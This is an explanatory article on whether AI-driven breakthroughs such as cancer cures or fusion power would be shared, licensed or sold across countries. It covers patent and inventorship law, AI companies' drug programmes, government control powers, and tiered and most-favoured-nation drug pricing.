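# Would AI Breakthroughs Such as Fusion Power or Cancer Cures Be Shared Between Countries or Sold?

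## What a breakthrough is and how it can reach other countries

A breakthrough is a new technology of very large civilian value, such as a drug that cures a common cancer or a power plant that runs on nuclear fusion, the process that heats the sun by joining light atoms. Companies and laboratories in several countries now use artificial intelligence (AI) to pursue both. If one succeeds, people in other countries might buy the result, make it under licence, receive it as a gift, or go without. Policy researchers use the term "benefit sharing" for deliberate efforts to give other countries more of AI's gains than the market would.

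Two older inventions show how widely the outcomes can differ. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes both as part of its argument that everyone has a claim to benefit from advanced technology. The first is the obstetric forceps. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed it in the early 1600s for difficult births, when the alternatives included caesarean sections that were often fatal. They kept the instrument secret for more than three generations by carrying it in closed bags and using it under surgical drapes. Their monopoly ended after 1723, when the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn publicly demonstrated a similar device that he had invented independently. Within a decade forceps were standard practice, first in Europe and then more widely.

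The second is the three-point seat belt, which Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented in 1959. Volvo filed an "open" patent, which let any manufacturer use the design without paying royalties, and carmakers around the world quickly took it up. The belt halved the overall rate of injury in accidents and raised the odds of surviving a serious crash by a third. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh estimate that it has saved 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. How much of that was due to the open patent is uncertain, since rival carmakers might have bought licences or designed around the patent had Volvo charged for it. The effect of sharing is clearer in the forceps case, because other surgeons took up the instrument within ten years of seeing one.

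### The parts of a breakthrough

Volvo gave away its seat belt design, but every other carmaker still had to pay for the webbing, the buckles and the workers. Any breakthrough can likewise be divided into at least five things that can cross a border separately.

The idea is the knowledge of what works, such as the structure of a molecule or the layout of a reactor. The patent is a legal right that a government grants, usually for twenty years, to stop others from making, using or selling the invention within its territory. In return, the owner publishes a description of the invention. Know-how is the practical knowledge of how to make the thing, such as how fast to stir the tank or which welds crack after a month, which a patent or scientific paper does not fully convey. The finished product is the vial of medicine or the power station. The profits are the money it earns, which an owner can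 send abroad while keeping everything else at home. A company can export vials and keep its know-how secret, or it can waive its patent and leave foreign manufacturers to work out the production process.

Economists call a good non-rival when one party can use it without leaving less for others. Ideas such as a drug formula are non-rival, unlike products such as a dose of the drug. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe the world's accumulated knowledge as a public good, which is non-rival and also non-excludable, meaning that it is hard to stop people from benefiting even if they do not pay. A new breakthrough usually starts out non-rival but excludable. Its owner can exclude others by keeping the idea secret, enforcing a patent, holding back the know-how, or offering only a service, such as treatment at the owner's clinics, without handing over the technology.

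All of these barriers are imperfect. Secrecy fails when someone else makes the same discovery, as Palfijn did, and AI may make this more common if several companies set similar models to work on the same problem. A patent expires on a known date and applies only in the countries that granted it. Know-how has no expiry date, but employees take it with them when they change jobs.

### Sale, licence, gift and refusal

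| Route | Who decides | Who pays | What the receiving country can then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | The owner sets terms; foreign patients, health services or utilities accept or decline | The buyer | Use the product for as long as it can pay and the seller keeps supplying |
| Licence | The owner, or the receiving country's government if it overrides the patent | The licensed manufacturer, through royalties, and its customers | Make the product itself, if the know-how comes with the permission |
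| Gift | The owner, or a government or charity that pays the owner | Shareholders, taxpayers or donors | Use donated products until they run out; build from donated designs if it has the industry |
| Refusal | The owner, or the owner's government | The excluded country, by going without | Wait, or find the breakthrough itself |

A voluntary licence is the owner's permission for another firm to make and sell a product on agreed terms. A compulsory licence is a government's permission to make a patented product without the patent owner's consent, in return for payment to the owner. Governments refuse to share a breakthrough mainly through export controls and sanctions. Export controls are laws that forbid sending listed goods, software or knowledge abroad without a permit.

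In practice the routes mix. One owner could sell a drug in rich countries, license it for poor ones and, on its government's orders, keep it from a rival state. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept free provision, subsidy, market access where prices do not unduly limit use, and the redistribution of profits, without favouring any one of them, so long as people end up with goods or services they can actually use. A free patent does little for a country with no factory that could work from it. Such a country lacks what economists call absorptive capacity, the ability to put a technology to use given its skills, institutions, money and infrastructure.

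Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also allow for restrictions on knowledge when a technology is dual-use, by which they mean that it could do significant harm as well as good. (In export control, the term is narrower and covers technology with both civilian and military uses.) They suggest that when the knowledge is risky, other countries can still benefit through tools or services without receiving the knowledge itself. However, a country that receives only the product is much more dependent on the supplier's future decisions than one that can manufacture it.

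### Why a medicine and a fusion plant differ

Suppose a technology costs F to find and each unit costs c to make. If n people or places use it, the cost for each is F/n + c. For many medicines, F is very large and c is small. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, cites an estimate that the three phases of clinical trials for a cancer drug take 10.8 years and cost $670.8 million on average, counting failed programmes and the cost of capital. A drug that enters trials has less than a 5% chance of getting through all three. Spread over a million patients, $670.8 million comes to about $671 each. Treating one more patient in another country adds only c, which can be very small for a simple pill because a competent chemist with the formula can often copy it.

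Arguments over access to medicines are mostly about permission to make them and the price. A medicine's owner can charge far more than the cost of making each unit, c, only while it can stop others from copying it. The usual defence of stopping them is that somebody has to recover the fixed cost of development, F.

To use fusion power, which no company yet sells, a country would have to build entire power stations. Each site would need its own reactor, equipment for turning heat into electricity, and a connection to a grid that can carry the output. Any number of countries could use the same blueprints, as with a drug formula, but a government that received them for free would still have to pay for construction. For a poor country, the lack of finance, components and trained engineers would probably be a bigger obstacle than the patent.

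The contrast between cancer drugs and fusion is one of degree. Manufacturers grow some cancer drugs, such as antibodies, in living cells, and copying these takes much of the original maker's know-how as well as the formula. But better control software for a fusion reactor, which AI could well supply, would cost almost nothing to copy.

### AI and cancer in late 2026

No AI-made cancer cure exists yet. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last checked on November 18, 2026, lists no AI-discovered drug with full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the FDA should decide on in early 2027. Two others have reached phase 3, the large trials that compare a drug with the alternative: rentosertib, for lung scarring, and GB-0895, for severe asthma. None of the three treats cancer. People also disagree about which drugs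 count as AI-discovered, because AI can pick the target in the body, design the molecule, or only help rank candidates. The research head at Nimbus, which discovered zasocitinib, rejects the description "first AI-approved drug" for a compound that dates from 2020.

AI drug companies are nevertheless most active in cancer, according to *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, another 2026 review. Early results are mixed. The AI vendor IntuitionLabs reports that, among patients who had already received many treatments for HER2 cancers (named after a growth-driving protein), 28% responded to the drug IAM1363. It also reports that the software and drug company Schrödinger halted its drug candidate SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths.

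Advocates most often cite a figure from phase 1, which tests safety and dose in a few dozen people. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 24 AI-generated molecules had completed phase 1 by the end of 2023 and 21 had succeeded, against a historical rate of 40–65%. In phase 2, the first real test of whether a drug works, about 40% succeeded, which is the ordinary rate. One explanation for the phase 1 result, which *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* attributes to Bender and colleagues, is that most AI programmes have aimed at well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely. A safe, well-made molecule can still fail in phase 2 because the theory of the disease is wrong.

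If both rates held, about 35 of every 100 AI molecules would get through phases 1 and 2, compared with 16 to 26 of 100 ordinary ones. That would be a real gain, but 24 molecules are weak evidence for it. The *Risk-Tiered Validation Framework* review adds that much of the data comes from the companies' own disclosures. The count also stops in 2023, so it is almost no evidence of what the much stronger models of 2026 can design.

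The forecasts go far beyond this record. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, began marketing its shares with a video in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, named cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his prediction that they "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". The founders' letter to investors says more cautiously that AI will speed up medicine and could "potentially" cure such diseases. In an October 2024 essay, Amodei had also made the timeline conditional on powerful AI arriving first, as EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* points out.

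Constantin reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called the ten-year goal impossible. The cardiologist Eric Topol, who describes himself as very optimistic about AI in health, also called it impossible. *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026) collects Topol's reply and others, several of which cite the time clinical trials take. Dave Ricks, the CEO of the drug company Eli Lilly, wrote that "randomized human proof is the long pole in the tent" and that biology is still largely unmapped. The head of a cancer-drug company noted that a drug entering trials today would reach patients in the 2030s. He thought it more realistic that advanced cancer would become a chronic condition, as HIV has.

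Both sides have something to sell, so it is safer to judge their claims by how long trials take than by who is making them. A drug that began trials in January 2027 and took the average 10.8 years would finish in late 2037, about a year after Amodei's decade ends. Some drugs can finish faster than average, because a large effect on a fast-moving cancer shows up in survival rates sooner. Many drugs can also go through trials at once, so AI could greatly increase the number of new treatments without shortening the time each one takes. The length of trials is therefore a strong reason to doubt that all cancer will end by 2036, but only a weak reason to doubt that there will be several major advances by then.

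Cancer is many diseases, and progress against them comes one type at a time. Together they caused around 20 million new cases and close to 10 million deaths in 2022, according to estimates in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence's Potential to Enhance Conventional Anticancer Drug Development*. Two drug results reported in 2026 each extended survival in one type of cancer, but neither was a cure. In October, The Cancer Letter's *Daraxonrasib improves OS across metastatic pancreatic cancer subgroups* reported that people with previously treated pancreatic cancer that had spread lived longer on daraxonrasib than on chemotherapy. Two weeks later, its *Tarlatamab + durvalumab extends survival for patients with aggressive small cell lung cancer* reported that adding tarlatamab to an existing drug, durvalumab, lengthened median survival by more than eight months and cut the risk of death by 58%.

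Even within one organ, cancers can need different drugs because their mutations differ. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, describes drugs that bond to a chemical attachment point created by one mutation, G12C, in the cancer-driving protein KRAS. Tumours with other KRAS mutations lack this attachment point. Tumours that have it can restart their growth signals by another path, so developers are testing these drugs together with a second one that blocks a protein called SHP2. A "cure for cancer" would therefore probably arrive as a long series of products and combinations, with separate patents and trials and often different owners. The choice between selling, licensing, giving away and refusing to share would arise for each one.

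## Who controls a breakthrough made with AI

The owner of a new drug or reactor design makes the first decision about sharing it, although a government can sometimes overrule that decision. Ownership is harder to settle when an AI model did much of the work. The laboratory that used the model has a claim, and the company that built it might have one too. Under patent law, however, it may be that neither counts as an inventor.

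### What the customer keeps

Under the standard terms of both Anthropic and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, customers own what the models produce for them. Each company assigns to the customer whatever rights it has in the output, "if any", and so in effect promises not to claim the result. This does not make the result patentable, and another customer who asks the same model a similar question may get and own a similar answer. Large customers also negotiate their own contracts, which are rarely public. Usually, though, a drug company that finds a molecule with ChatGPT decides where to sell it, just as if one of its own chemists had designed it.

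In early 2026, OpenAI's executives suggested that this might change. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026), the chief financial officer, expected new ways of charging as AI moved into fields such as drug discovery and energy systems. These included licences, deals over intellectual property such as patents, and outcome-based pricing, in which customers pay according to what the AI achieves. All of them would give OpenAI a share of the value its models help create. Two weeks later, chief executive Sam Altman said that OpenAI might, for example, cover a drug company's costs for using its models and then "get some royalty" from the discoveries, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026). He added that OpenAI had no such partnerships at the time.

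Albergotti (2026), the technology editor of the news site Semafor, thought drug companies would refuse OpenAI's royalty proposal. In *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work*, he argued that clinical trials hold medicine back much more than a shortage of candidate drugs does, and that AI-designed candidates are no more likely than others to win approval. He compared the offer to giving the novelist Stephen King a free copy of Microsoft Word in return for a share of his next book. One of OpenAI's own papers supports part of his argument, reporting that clinical trials take nearly 7.5 years on average and that the cost of developing a drug doubles about every nine years.

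A royalty deal is not obviously attractive to OpenAI either. If it waived $10 million in fees for each drug entering trials, and 5% of those drugs succeeded, roughly the rate for cancer drugs, it would need $200 million from each success to break even. At a 2% royalty, each successful drug would have to bring in $10 billion in sales, most of it a decade or more later. Albergotti quotes Altman's reply that AI-driven science may need so much capital that OpenAI should sometimes think of itself as an investor. That reasoning applies better to a small biotech company with no cash than to Pfizer, which can pay for the software.

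The comparison with Word also gets weaker as the models improve. If only one company sold a model that reliably picked drugs that work in patients, it could probably demand a share of the drugs' sales. As long as several companies sell similar models for a fee, drug makers have little reason to agree to that.

A percentage royalty would give the AI company an interest in the drug's price. The company would earn nothing from donated doses and less from cheaper ones, so a drug maker that wanted to donate doses or license the drug cheaply might need the company's consent, depending on the contract. The company might agree readily, since sales in the poorest countries would bring in little anyway. Friar's essay does not discuss prices in poorer countries.

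AI companies also have some control before a discovery, because they decide who may use their strongest biology models. OpenAI offered its life sciences model GPT-Rosalind only to approved organisations such as Amgen and Moderna, partly to prevent misuse, as Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* reported. Applicants must show strong security and governance controls, which would probably be harder for a university in a poor country than for a company like Amgen.

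### AI companies as owners

An AI company that wants more than a royalty can look for drugs itself. Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it would do so, starting with early laboratory work on diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs to tackle diseases big pharma*. Anthropic's executives said that choosing these diseases let the company avoid competing directly with the drug makers who buy its tools, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Anthropic Enters the Health-Care Arena* (2026).

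Other AI companies are also moving into drug development. Google's parent company, Alphabet, already owns the drug developer Isomorphic Labs. *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers* (Ellis-Taitt, 2026) reports that OpenAI has bought a platform for coordinating drug programmes.

Anthropic acquired two of its first programmes when it bought Mithril Medicine in July for an undisclosed price. Mithril had one full-time employee, its founder Cody Tranbarger, who used Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories. According to 凤凰网's *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026), both programmes target rare inherited diseases in which muscle cells lose their connection to the surrounding tissue, and Mithril is trying to restore that connection with an antibody that binds to both the cells and the tissue.

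Mithril has tested the idea in mice for one of the two diseases, LAMA2-related congenital muscular dystrophy. Mice on the highest dose had about twice the grip strength of untreated mice. Four of the eight untreated mice died during the study, compared with one on the highest dose, but with so few animals the difference could easily be chance. Human trials could start at the end of 2028 at the earliest, according to 龙 in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

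Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, confirmed to Reuters that the company also has its own laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026). A spokesperson later said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. Two people familiar with the work told Reuters that Anthropic had a trust problem, because customers may worry about what it learns from them while it runs its own programmes. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) names six partners, including the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb. Coverage of the partnerships does not disclose who owns the results.

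The coverage of Anthropic's drug programmes so far records no commitment on what a drug would cost, whether manufacturers in poorer countries could get a licence, or which patients would come first. The closest statement is about a separate scheme, which offers rare-disease researchers $50,000 each in Claude credits. Anthropic said the scheme would extend AI's benefits to "areas that might not emerge naturally through market forces", as ASCO AI in Oncology reported. That statement is about which diseases get studied, and a company can keep to it while charging a very high price for a drug.

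Drugs for rare diseases tend to be expensive because few patients share the fixed cost. If development costs $100 million and 5,000 people ever take the drug, that comes to $20,000 per patient before the cost of manufacture. Calling the muscular dystrophies "neglected" can mislead, because in global health the word usually refers to infections such as sleeping sickness, which mostly affect people in poor countries. The muscular dystrophies are rare everywhere, and health services in rich countries could pay for a treatment.

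Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' financial interests. They could defend selling a drug at cost, but this legal form does not require them to do so.

### Whether anyone can patent an AI's invention

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, went to courts around the world to argue that an AI can be an inventor. He had applied for patents on a food container and a flashing light and named his AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor. South Africa, which does not examine applications on their merits, granted one in 2021. He lost nearly everywhere else. In the United States, the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, ruled in 2022 that only a human being can be an inventor. It did not decide whether a human can patent something invented with an AI's help.

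Under guidance the US Patent and Trademark Office issued in November 2025, its examiners treat AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and apply the ordinary test of whether a human conceived the invention. That person must have formed in their own mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention".

Some drug design already fits this test badly. The article by 龙 describes work at Divergence Labs, one of Anthropic's partners, on a food allergy drug meant to remove an allergy antibody called IgE from immune cells. Researchers set that goal, and Claude turned it into a detailed specification and then, with little supervision, generated about 35,000 antibody designs in a month. Early screening found 20 that could remove IgE from the cells, and three of those did it better than an existing standard drug.

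A court might well say that no human conceived those three antibodies. In a 1994 dispute over the HIV drug AZT, the Federal Circuit held that government scientists who had tested the drug were not co-inventors under most of the patents at issue, because the company's scientists had already formed the idea of using it against HIV. By that reasoning, testing a design that Claude produced would not make someone its inventor. But US courts have also held that nobody has conceived some complex biological substances until someone has made and identified them. On that view, the researchers who picked out the three working antibodies have a decent claim to be their inventors.

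It may take years to find out whether a patent on a drug developed with AI is valid. The patent office presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors, so the most likely challenger is a rival manufacturer that wants to sell a copy. That rival has no reason to sue until the drug is making money, and the owner could then lose a patent it had relied on since before the clinical trials.

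European patent rules are less strict in practice. The European Patent Office rejected the AI system DABUS as an inventor, and its board of appeal upheld the decision in 2021. But the office doesn't check whether the person named as inventor made the invention, and the board said it knew of no case law that would stop a machine's user or owner from naming themselves. In 2024, Germany's highest civil court ruled that Stephen Thaler, who created DABUS, could name himself as the inventor who had prompted it.

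China's patent office said in guidelines from December 2024 that an AI cannot be an inventor, and that a person who worked with one can be named only if they made a creative contribution to the invention's substantive features. All three systems therefore accept inventions that people make with AI's help. It is less clear whether an invention qualifies when the person did little more than ask the AI for it, and owners have an incentive to overstate the person's contribution.

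If an owner failed to get a patent, the effect on other countries would depend on the product. A simple pill is easy to copy, and its label names the active ingredient, so manufacturers anywhere could make it. They might still have to wait, because many countries temporarily bar makers of copies from relying on the original company's trial results. In the United States, that protection lasts five years for most new small-molecule drugs and twelve for drugs such as antibodies, regardless of who or what invented them. A company that expected only five years without competition might charge more during that time or decide not to pay for trials. Without trials, poorer countries would be free to make the drug but would have no evidence that it worked.

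Secrecy is a much better option for a fusion reactor's control software or the recipe for growing an antibody than for a simple pill, because the owner can keep either inside its own buildings. US trade secret law protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, provided that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The protection does not require a human inventor and has no end date. If the owner chose secrecy over a patent, foreign engineers would not get the published description that comes with a patent. Refusing patents to AI-made inventions would therefore improve access most for simple pills, and could reduce access to fusion technology.

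### What a government can do with a private invention

Both of the AI companies most involved in these questions are American, so US law matters most. The patent office screens applications for security risks and shows the sensitive ones to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, such an order lasts up to a year, and the government can keep renewing it. Inventors who comply can claim compensation, but they can lose the right to a patent and go to prison if they disobey. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, counted roughly 6,000 orders in force in the early 2020s.

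Publishing a cancer drug would probably not meet that standard. Energy inventions are more likely to be restricted. Steven Aftergood, then at the Federation, drew attention to a 1971 screening list that marked solar cells for possible restriction if they were more than 20% efficient, a level that ordinary rooftop panels now exceed. But the system works through patent applications, so it misses inventions that companies keep as trade secrets.

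Other powers let the government use an invention instead of hiding it. A federal statute allows the US government, or a contractor working for it, to use any invention covered by a US patent without the owner's permission, and the owner can sue only for reasonable compensation. Officials could use this to buy cheap copies of a cure for veterans' hospitals. The statute would not help a manufacturer in Kenya that wanted to supply Kenyan patients. If the owner held a patent there, the manufacturer would need the owner's agreement or a compulsory licence from the Kenyan government. The statute also gives the US government no right to the know-how.

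Public research money comes with more conditions. The US Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities and companies own what they invent with federal funds, but the government keeps a free licence to use the invention worldwide on its own behalf. A funding agency can also reserve extra rights needed to meet US obligations under an international agreement, which is one way the government could pass an invention on to other countries. If the owner fails to put the invention to use or to meet health needs, the agency can "march in" and license it to someone else. No agency did so in the law's first four decades, despite petitions over expensive drugs.

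Since 2021 the US Department of Energy has generally required companies to manufacture inventions from its science and energy programmes substantially in the United States. A company could still export a fusion component covered by this rule, but it would be harder to license a foreign factory to make it.

These conditions do not apply to a company that pays for its own research. If AI moves discovery from universities to such companies, the government will have fewer ways to insist on access, at home or abroad.

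China's government has comparable powers. Anyone who makes an invention in China must pass a confidentiality review before seeking a patent abroad. Officials can also order wider use of an important patent held by a state-owned enterprise if the State Council, China's cabinet, approves and the users pay the enterprise a fee.

### What AI companies published and withheld in 2026

AI companies published many results in 2026. In October, OpenAI released a faster method for multiplying matrices, the large grids of numbers behind much of computing. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, 2026) reports that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps with the new method, compared with about n^2.37 with the best earlier one. Outside researchers have since proved the result independently, and anyone in any country can use the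 method.

Anthropic has released tools and basic science. In September it published faster versions of more than 30 open-source models that scientists use to predict and design biological molecules, according to its *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026). The average speed-up was about fourfold, which matters for researchers with little money because computing can be expensive. In an earlier protein design experiment, Anthropic let Claude spend up to $10,000 on computing for each target. Anthropic says its biology laboratory has also shared the structure of a particle found in simple cells.

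These releases cost the companies little, because none required giving up a product that could have sold for billions. US courts do not allow patents on mathematical formulas as such, and earlier record-breaking methods for matrix multiplication saved work only on matrices too large for any practical use. A discoverer also gets no credit for a mathematical result until other people can check it. The free biology tools may bring in revenue, because scientists can run them through Claude.

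By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to their cryptographic discoveries. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on December 5, they said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and said that they would not publish their methods.

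The statement mentions no secrecy order or other legal compulsion. The companies presented their silence as a responsible practice they had worked out with officials. In later cases too, a government on good terms with the companies involved may not need its formal powers. The episode also shows that a company can treat discoveries in the same field differently. Anthropic had recently published papers on lattice cryptography, which it says are unrelated to the weaknesses.

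Outsiders have to take the assessment on trust. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, and three US agencies had said on December 2 that there was no immediate and widespread threat. But in a separate notice the same day, the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two positions. Other governments can still adopt the remedy without learning what the flaw is, because the newer US encryption standards are public and, according to the companies, not affected by the weaknesses.

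A profitable cure doesn't closely resemble either case. Publishing a cancer drug's formula would not help anyone attack a bank, so the reason for withholding the cryptography does not apply. An owner also can't make money from a drug while hiding its existence, because it has to show the drug to regulators, doctors and patients. But the owner would give up far more by sharing a cure freely than OpenAI gave up by sharing its matrix method. Both cases are therefore weak evidence of whether AI companies would give a cure away or keep it from other countries. The cryptography case is a better guide to discoveries with military uses, which could include some fusion technology and any biological method that would also help someone make a pathogen. The companies might well take those discoveries to the US government first.

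Direct evidence on price may take years to arrive. If Mithril's drug enters human trials at the end of 2028 and takes the 7.5 years that OpenAI gives as the average, Anthropic would not have to set a price until about 2036. Evidence could come much sooner if an AI company bought medicines that are already on sale. Ellis-Taitt reports that Edward Kliphuis of the investment firm Sofinnova expects a leading AI company to buy a drug company in 2027.

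## How the sale of a cure decides who gets it

Companies sell most new medicines, and the prices they set in each country largely determine which patients get them. Suppose a company owns the patent on a cure in two countries and has already paid for the research. Each course of treatment costs $500 to make. In the rich country, one million patients could each pay up to $50,000, mostly through insurance or taxes. In the poor country, ten million patients could each pay up to $1,000.

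| Pricing | Rich country | Poor country | Company's profit | Patients left untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One high price | $50,000 | $50,000 | $49.5 billion | 10 million |
| One low price | $1,000 | $1,000 | $5.5 billion | None |
| Tiered pricing | $50,000 | $1,000 | $54.5 billion | None |
| Tiered, with the poor country paying cost | $50,000 | $500 | $49.5 billion | None |

If the company had to charge the same price everywhere, it would choose $50,000. It would treat only one patient in eleven but earn nine times as much as it would by treating everyone for $1,000. Tiered pricing means charging countries different prices for the same product, usually based on their income. It would earn the company $5 billion more than the single $50,000 price, and everyone would get the cure.

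In the last row, the company sells to the poor country at cost and earns the same as it would by not selling there, so leaving ten million people untreated would raise no extra money for research.

Real countries are less uniform than these two. Suppose 500,000 of the ten million patients in the poor country are well off and could each pay $25,000. The company would make $12.25 billion there by charging that price and selling only to them, compared with $5 billion at a price of $1,000. Sean Flynn, Aidan Hollis and Mike Palmedo argued in 2009 that patent owners often face this choice in very unequal countries. A company can sometimes avoid it by charging private clinics more than public hospitals. If most patients can't pay even the $500 manufacturing cost, no commercial price will reach them, and someone else has to cover the difference.

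### Resale across borders

Selling in the poor country adds $5 billion to the company's profit, but each dollar off the price in the rich country costs the company $1 million. If the low price in the poor country pulls the rich country's price down by more than $5,000, the company makes more profit by selling only in the rich country.

This can happen, for example, if traders buy the cure for $1,000 and resell it in the rich country. Each rich-country patient who switches to a resold course costs the company $49,000, because its profit on that patient falls from $49,500 to $500. If about 102,000 rich-country patients switched, or one in ten, the company would lose as much as it earns in the poor country.

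In 2002, investigators found that traders had diverted HIV drugs that GlaxoSmithKline had sold cheaply for use in Africa and resold them in Europe. The European Union (EU) responded the next year with a scheme that lets companies register and mark such products so that customs officers can stop them at the border. Within the EU, however, traders may legally buy a medicine in one member state and resell it in another where it costs more. That makes it harder for a company to charge Greece much less than Germany.

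A cure in pill form is easy to smuggle, but an antibody that has to stay cold until a hospital infuses it is much harder to resell. Patients can also travel abroad for a cure, as some people with hepatitis C did when theirs was far cheaper in other countries. Insured patients have little reason to do this, since their insurer pays most of the bill.

### Most-favoured-nation pricing in the United States

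Governments can also link drug prices across countries without any medicine crossing a border. Under reference pricing, which many European governments use, a government decides what to pay for a drug by looking at what other countries pay. The United States is now trying a version called most-favoured-nation pricing.

Semuels (2026), in *What Trump's Most-Favored-Nation Deal Means for Drug Prices*, cites research suggesting that Americans pay three to four times what people elsewhere pay for the same drugs. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to close the gap. According to Grossi (2026), in *CMS Finalizes Mandatory GLOBE Model to Test Lower Part B Drug Costs*, they set the target as the lowest price in any country that belongs to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and has an income per head of at least 60% of the US level.

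The 60% floor matters a great deal to poor countries because it keeps a low price in Kenya or Bangladesh from directly affecting the US target. If the United States instead matched the lowest price anywhere, the company in the example would have to sell everywhere at $1,000 or abandon the poor country. It would abandon the poor country, because it would have to charge everyone $5,000 to earn as much from one world price as it does from the rich country alone, and that is five times what the poor patients can pay.

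The administration is pursuing the policy through two programmes. The first is a set of deals with drug companies over Medicaid, which covers low-income Americans. Semuels reports that 26 companies had signed by the end of August 2026 in return for tariff relief. The terms are secret. In September, *White House claims drug pricing progress* (Lim, 2026) reported that officials were about to announce these prices for certain drugs in all 50 states' Medicaid programmes. The White House has said its deal with Pfizer also covers new medicines, which would make such deals relevant to a future cure.

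The second programme, GLOBE, starts on January 1, 2027 and applies to Medicare, which covers about 70 million people who are over 65 or disabled. Manufacturers will owe Medicare a rebate when the price of certain drugs exceeds an international benchmark. CMS's *GLOBE (Global Benchmark for Efficient Drug Pricing) Model*, a page by the agency that runs Medicare, lists cancer therapies among the drugs affected. Grossi reports that the programme covers areas with about a quarter of the patients in original Medicare, the government-run part. GLOBE excludes certain cell and gene therapies and drugs approved only for rare diseases.

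GLOBE compares US prices with those in 19 countries. The proposed list, which the law firm King & Spalding published, includes Switzerland, Japan, Spain and Czechia but no poor country. The proposal also required a reference country to have an economy of at least $400 billion, according to the pharmacy association AMCP (2025).

One of the proposed methods would also have adjusted each foreign price for the country's income per head. A fully proportional adjustment would count a $27,000 price in a country with 60% of US income as $45,000. It could protect tiered pricing even if the list included poor countries. In the example, a $1,000 price in a country with one-fiftieth of the rich country's income would count as $50,000, so the company could offer it without losing anything at home.

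GLOBE is small for now. The government plans to exempt companies that have signed separate deals with the White House, which may leave as few as four drugmakers in the programme, according to KSL's *Pharma lobby sues Trump administration over Medicare drug price cuts*. Officials cut their savings estimate from $11.9 billion to about $440 million over seven years. The industry's main lobby group sued in October to stop the programme, arguing that only Congress can change Medicare's prices in this way.

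#### Who loses access

The countries most exposed to the US policy are the reference countries that pay the least. If the example included a third country, with 200,000 patients who could each pay $30,000, selling there would earn the company $5.9 billion. But if the rich country then insisted on the same price for all its patients, the company would lose $20 billion at home, so it would sell in the third country only if it could charge at least $41,750. If the rich country applied the rule to only one patient in ten, the company would lose $2 billion and would still sell at $30,000.

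Researchers expect roughly this to happen in Europe. Thomas Hwang, who co-wrote an estimate that the first 17 deals would save Medicaid $8.6 billion a year, told Semuels that "long-term savings are likely illusory" because companies often respond by raising prices abroad. The United Kingdom has already agreed to pay more for drugs. Suhas Gondi of Harvard Medical School expects companies to delay or skip launches in some countries. His colleague Luca Maini found that companies did this in some lower-income European countries when other European governments used reference pricing.

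Evidence from 2026 suggests that US drug-pricing policy may be delaying launches elsewhere. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *27 Prozent weniger Markteinführungen in Europa* cites a market research firm's finding that launches of new medicines in Europe have fallen by 27% since May 2025, the month of Trump's order. This before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of US policy from everything else that changed. Euronews' *US push to cut drug prices could mean longer waits* (2026) describes a modelling study that also points to delays in lower-price markets. EconoTimes' *Biopharma Survey Flags EU5 Launch Risks Under U.S. MFN Policy* reports that an industry survey found companies changing their plans and worrying about European launches, but the survey did not confirm any cancellations.

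Countries outside the list could still pay more. Brazil, for example, caps the price of a new drug at the lowest price among a group of countries that includes France, Italy and Spain. If companies raise prices in those three because of US policy, Brazil's cap could rise too.

Companies often protect tiered pricing with secret discounts. The official price stays high, the health service gets some of its money back, and foreign governments cannot see the real price to copy it. GLOBE's benchmark is meant to get around this secrecy by using prices after discounts, which companies may submit voluntarily or the government can estimate from commercial data. Better information about real prices would help US officials bargain, but it would also make large discounts riskier for companies to offer. Secrecy also disadvantages poorer countries, because a health ministry cannot tell whether it is paying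 more than its neighbours.

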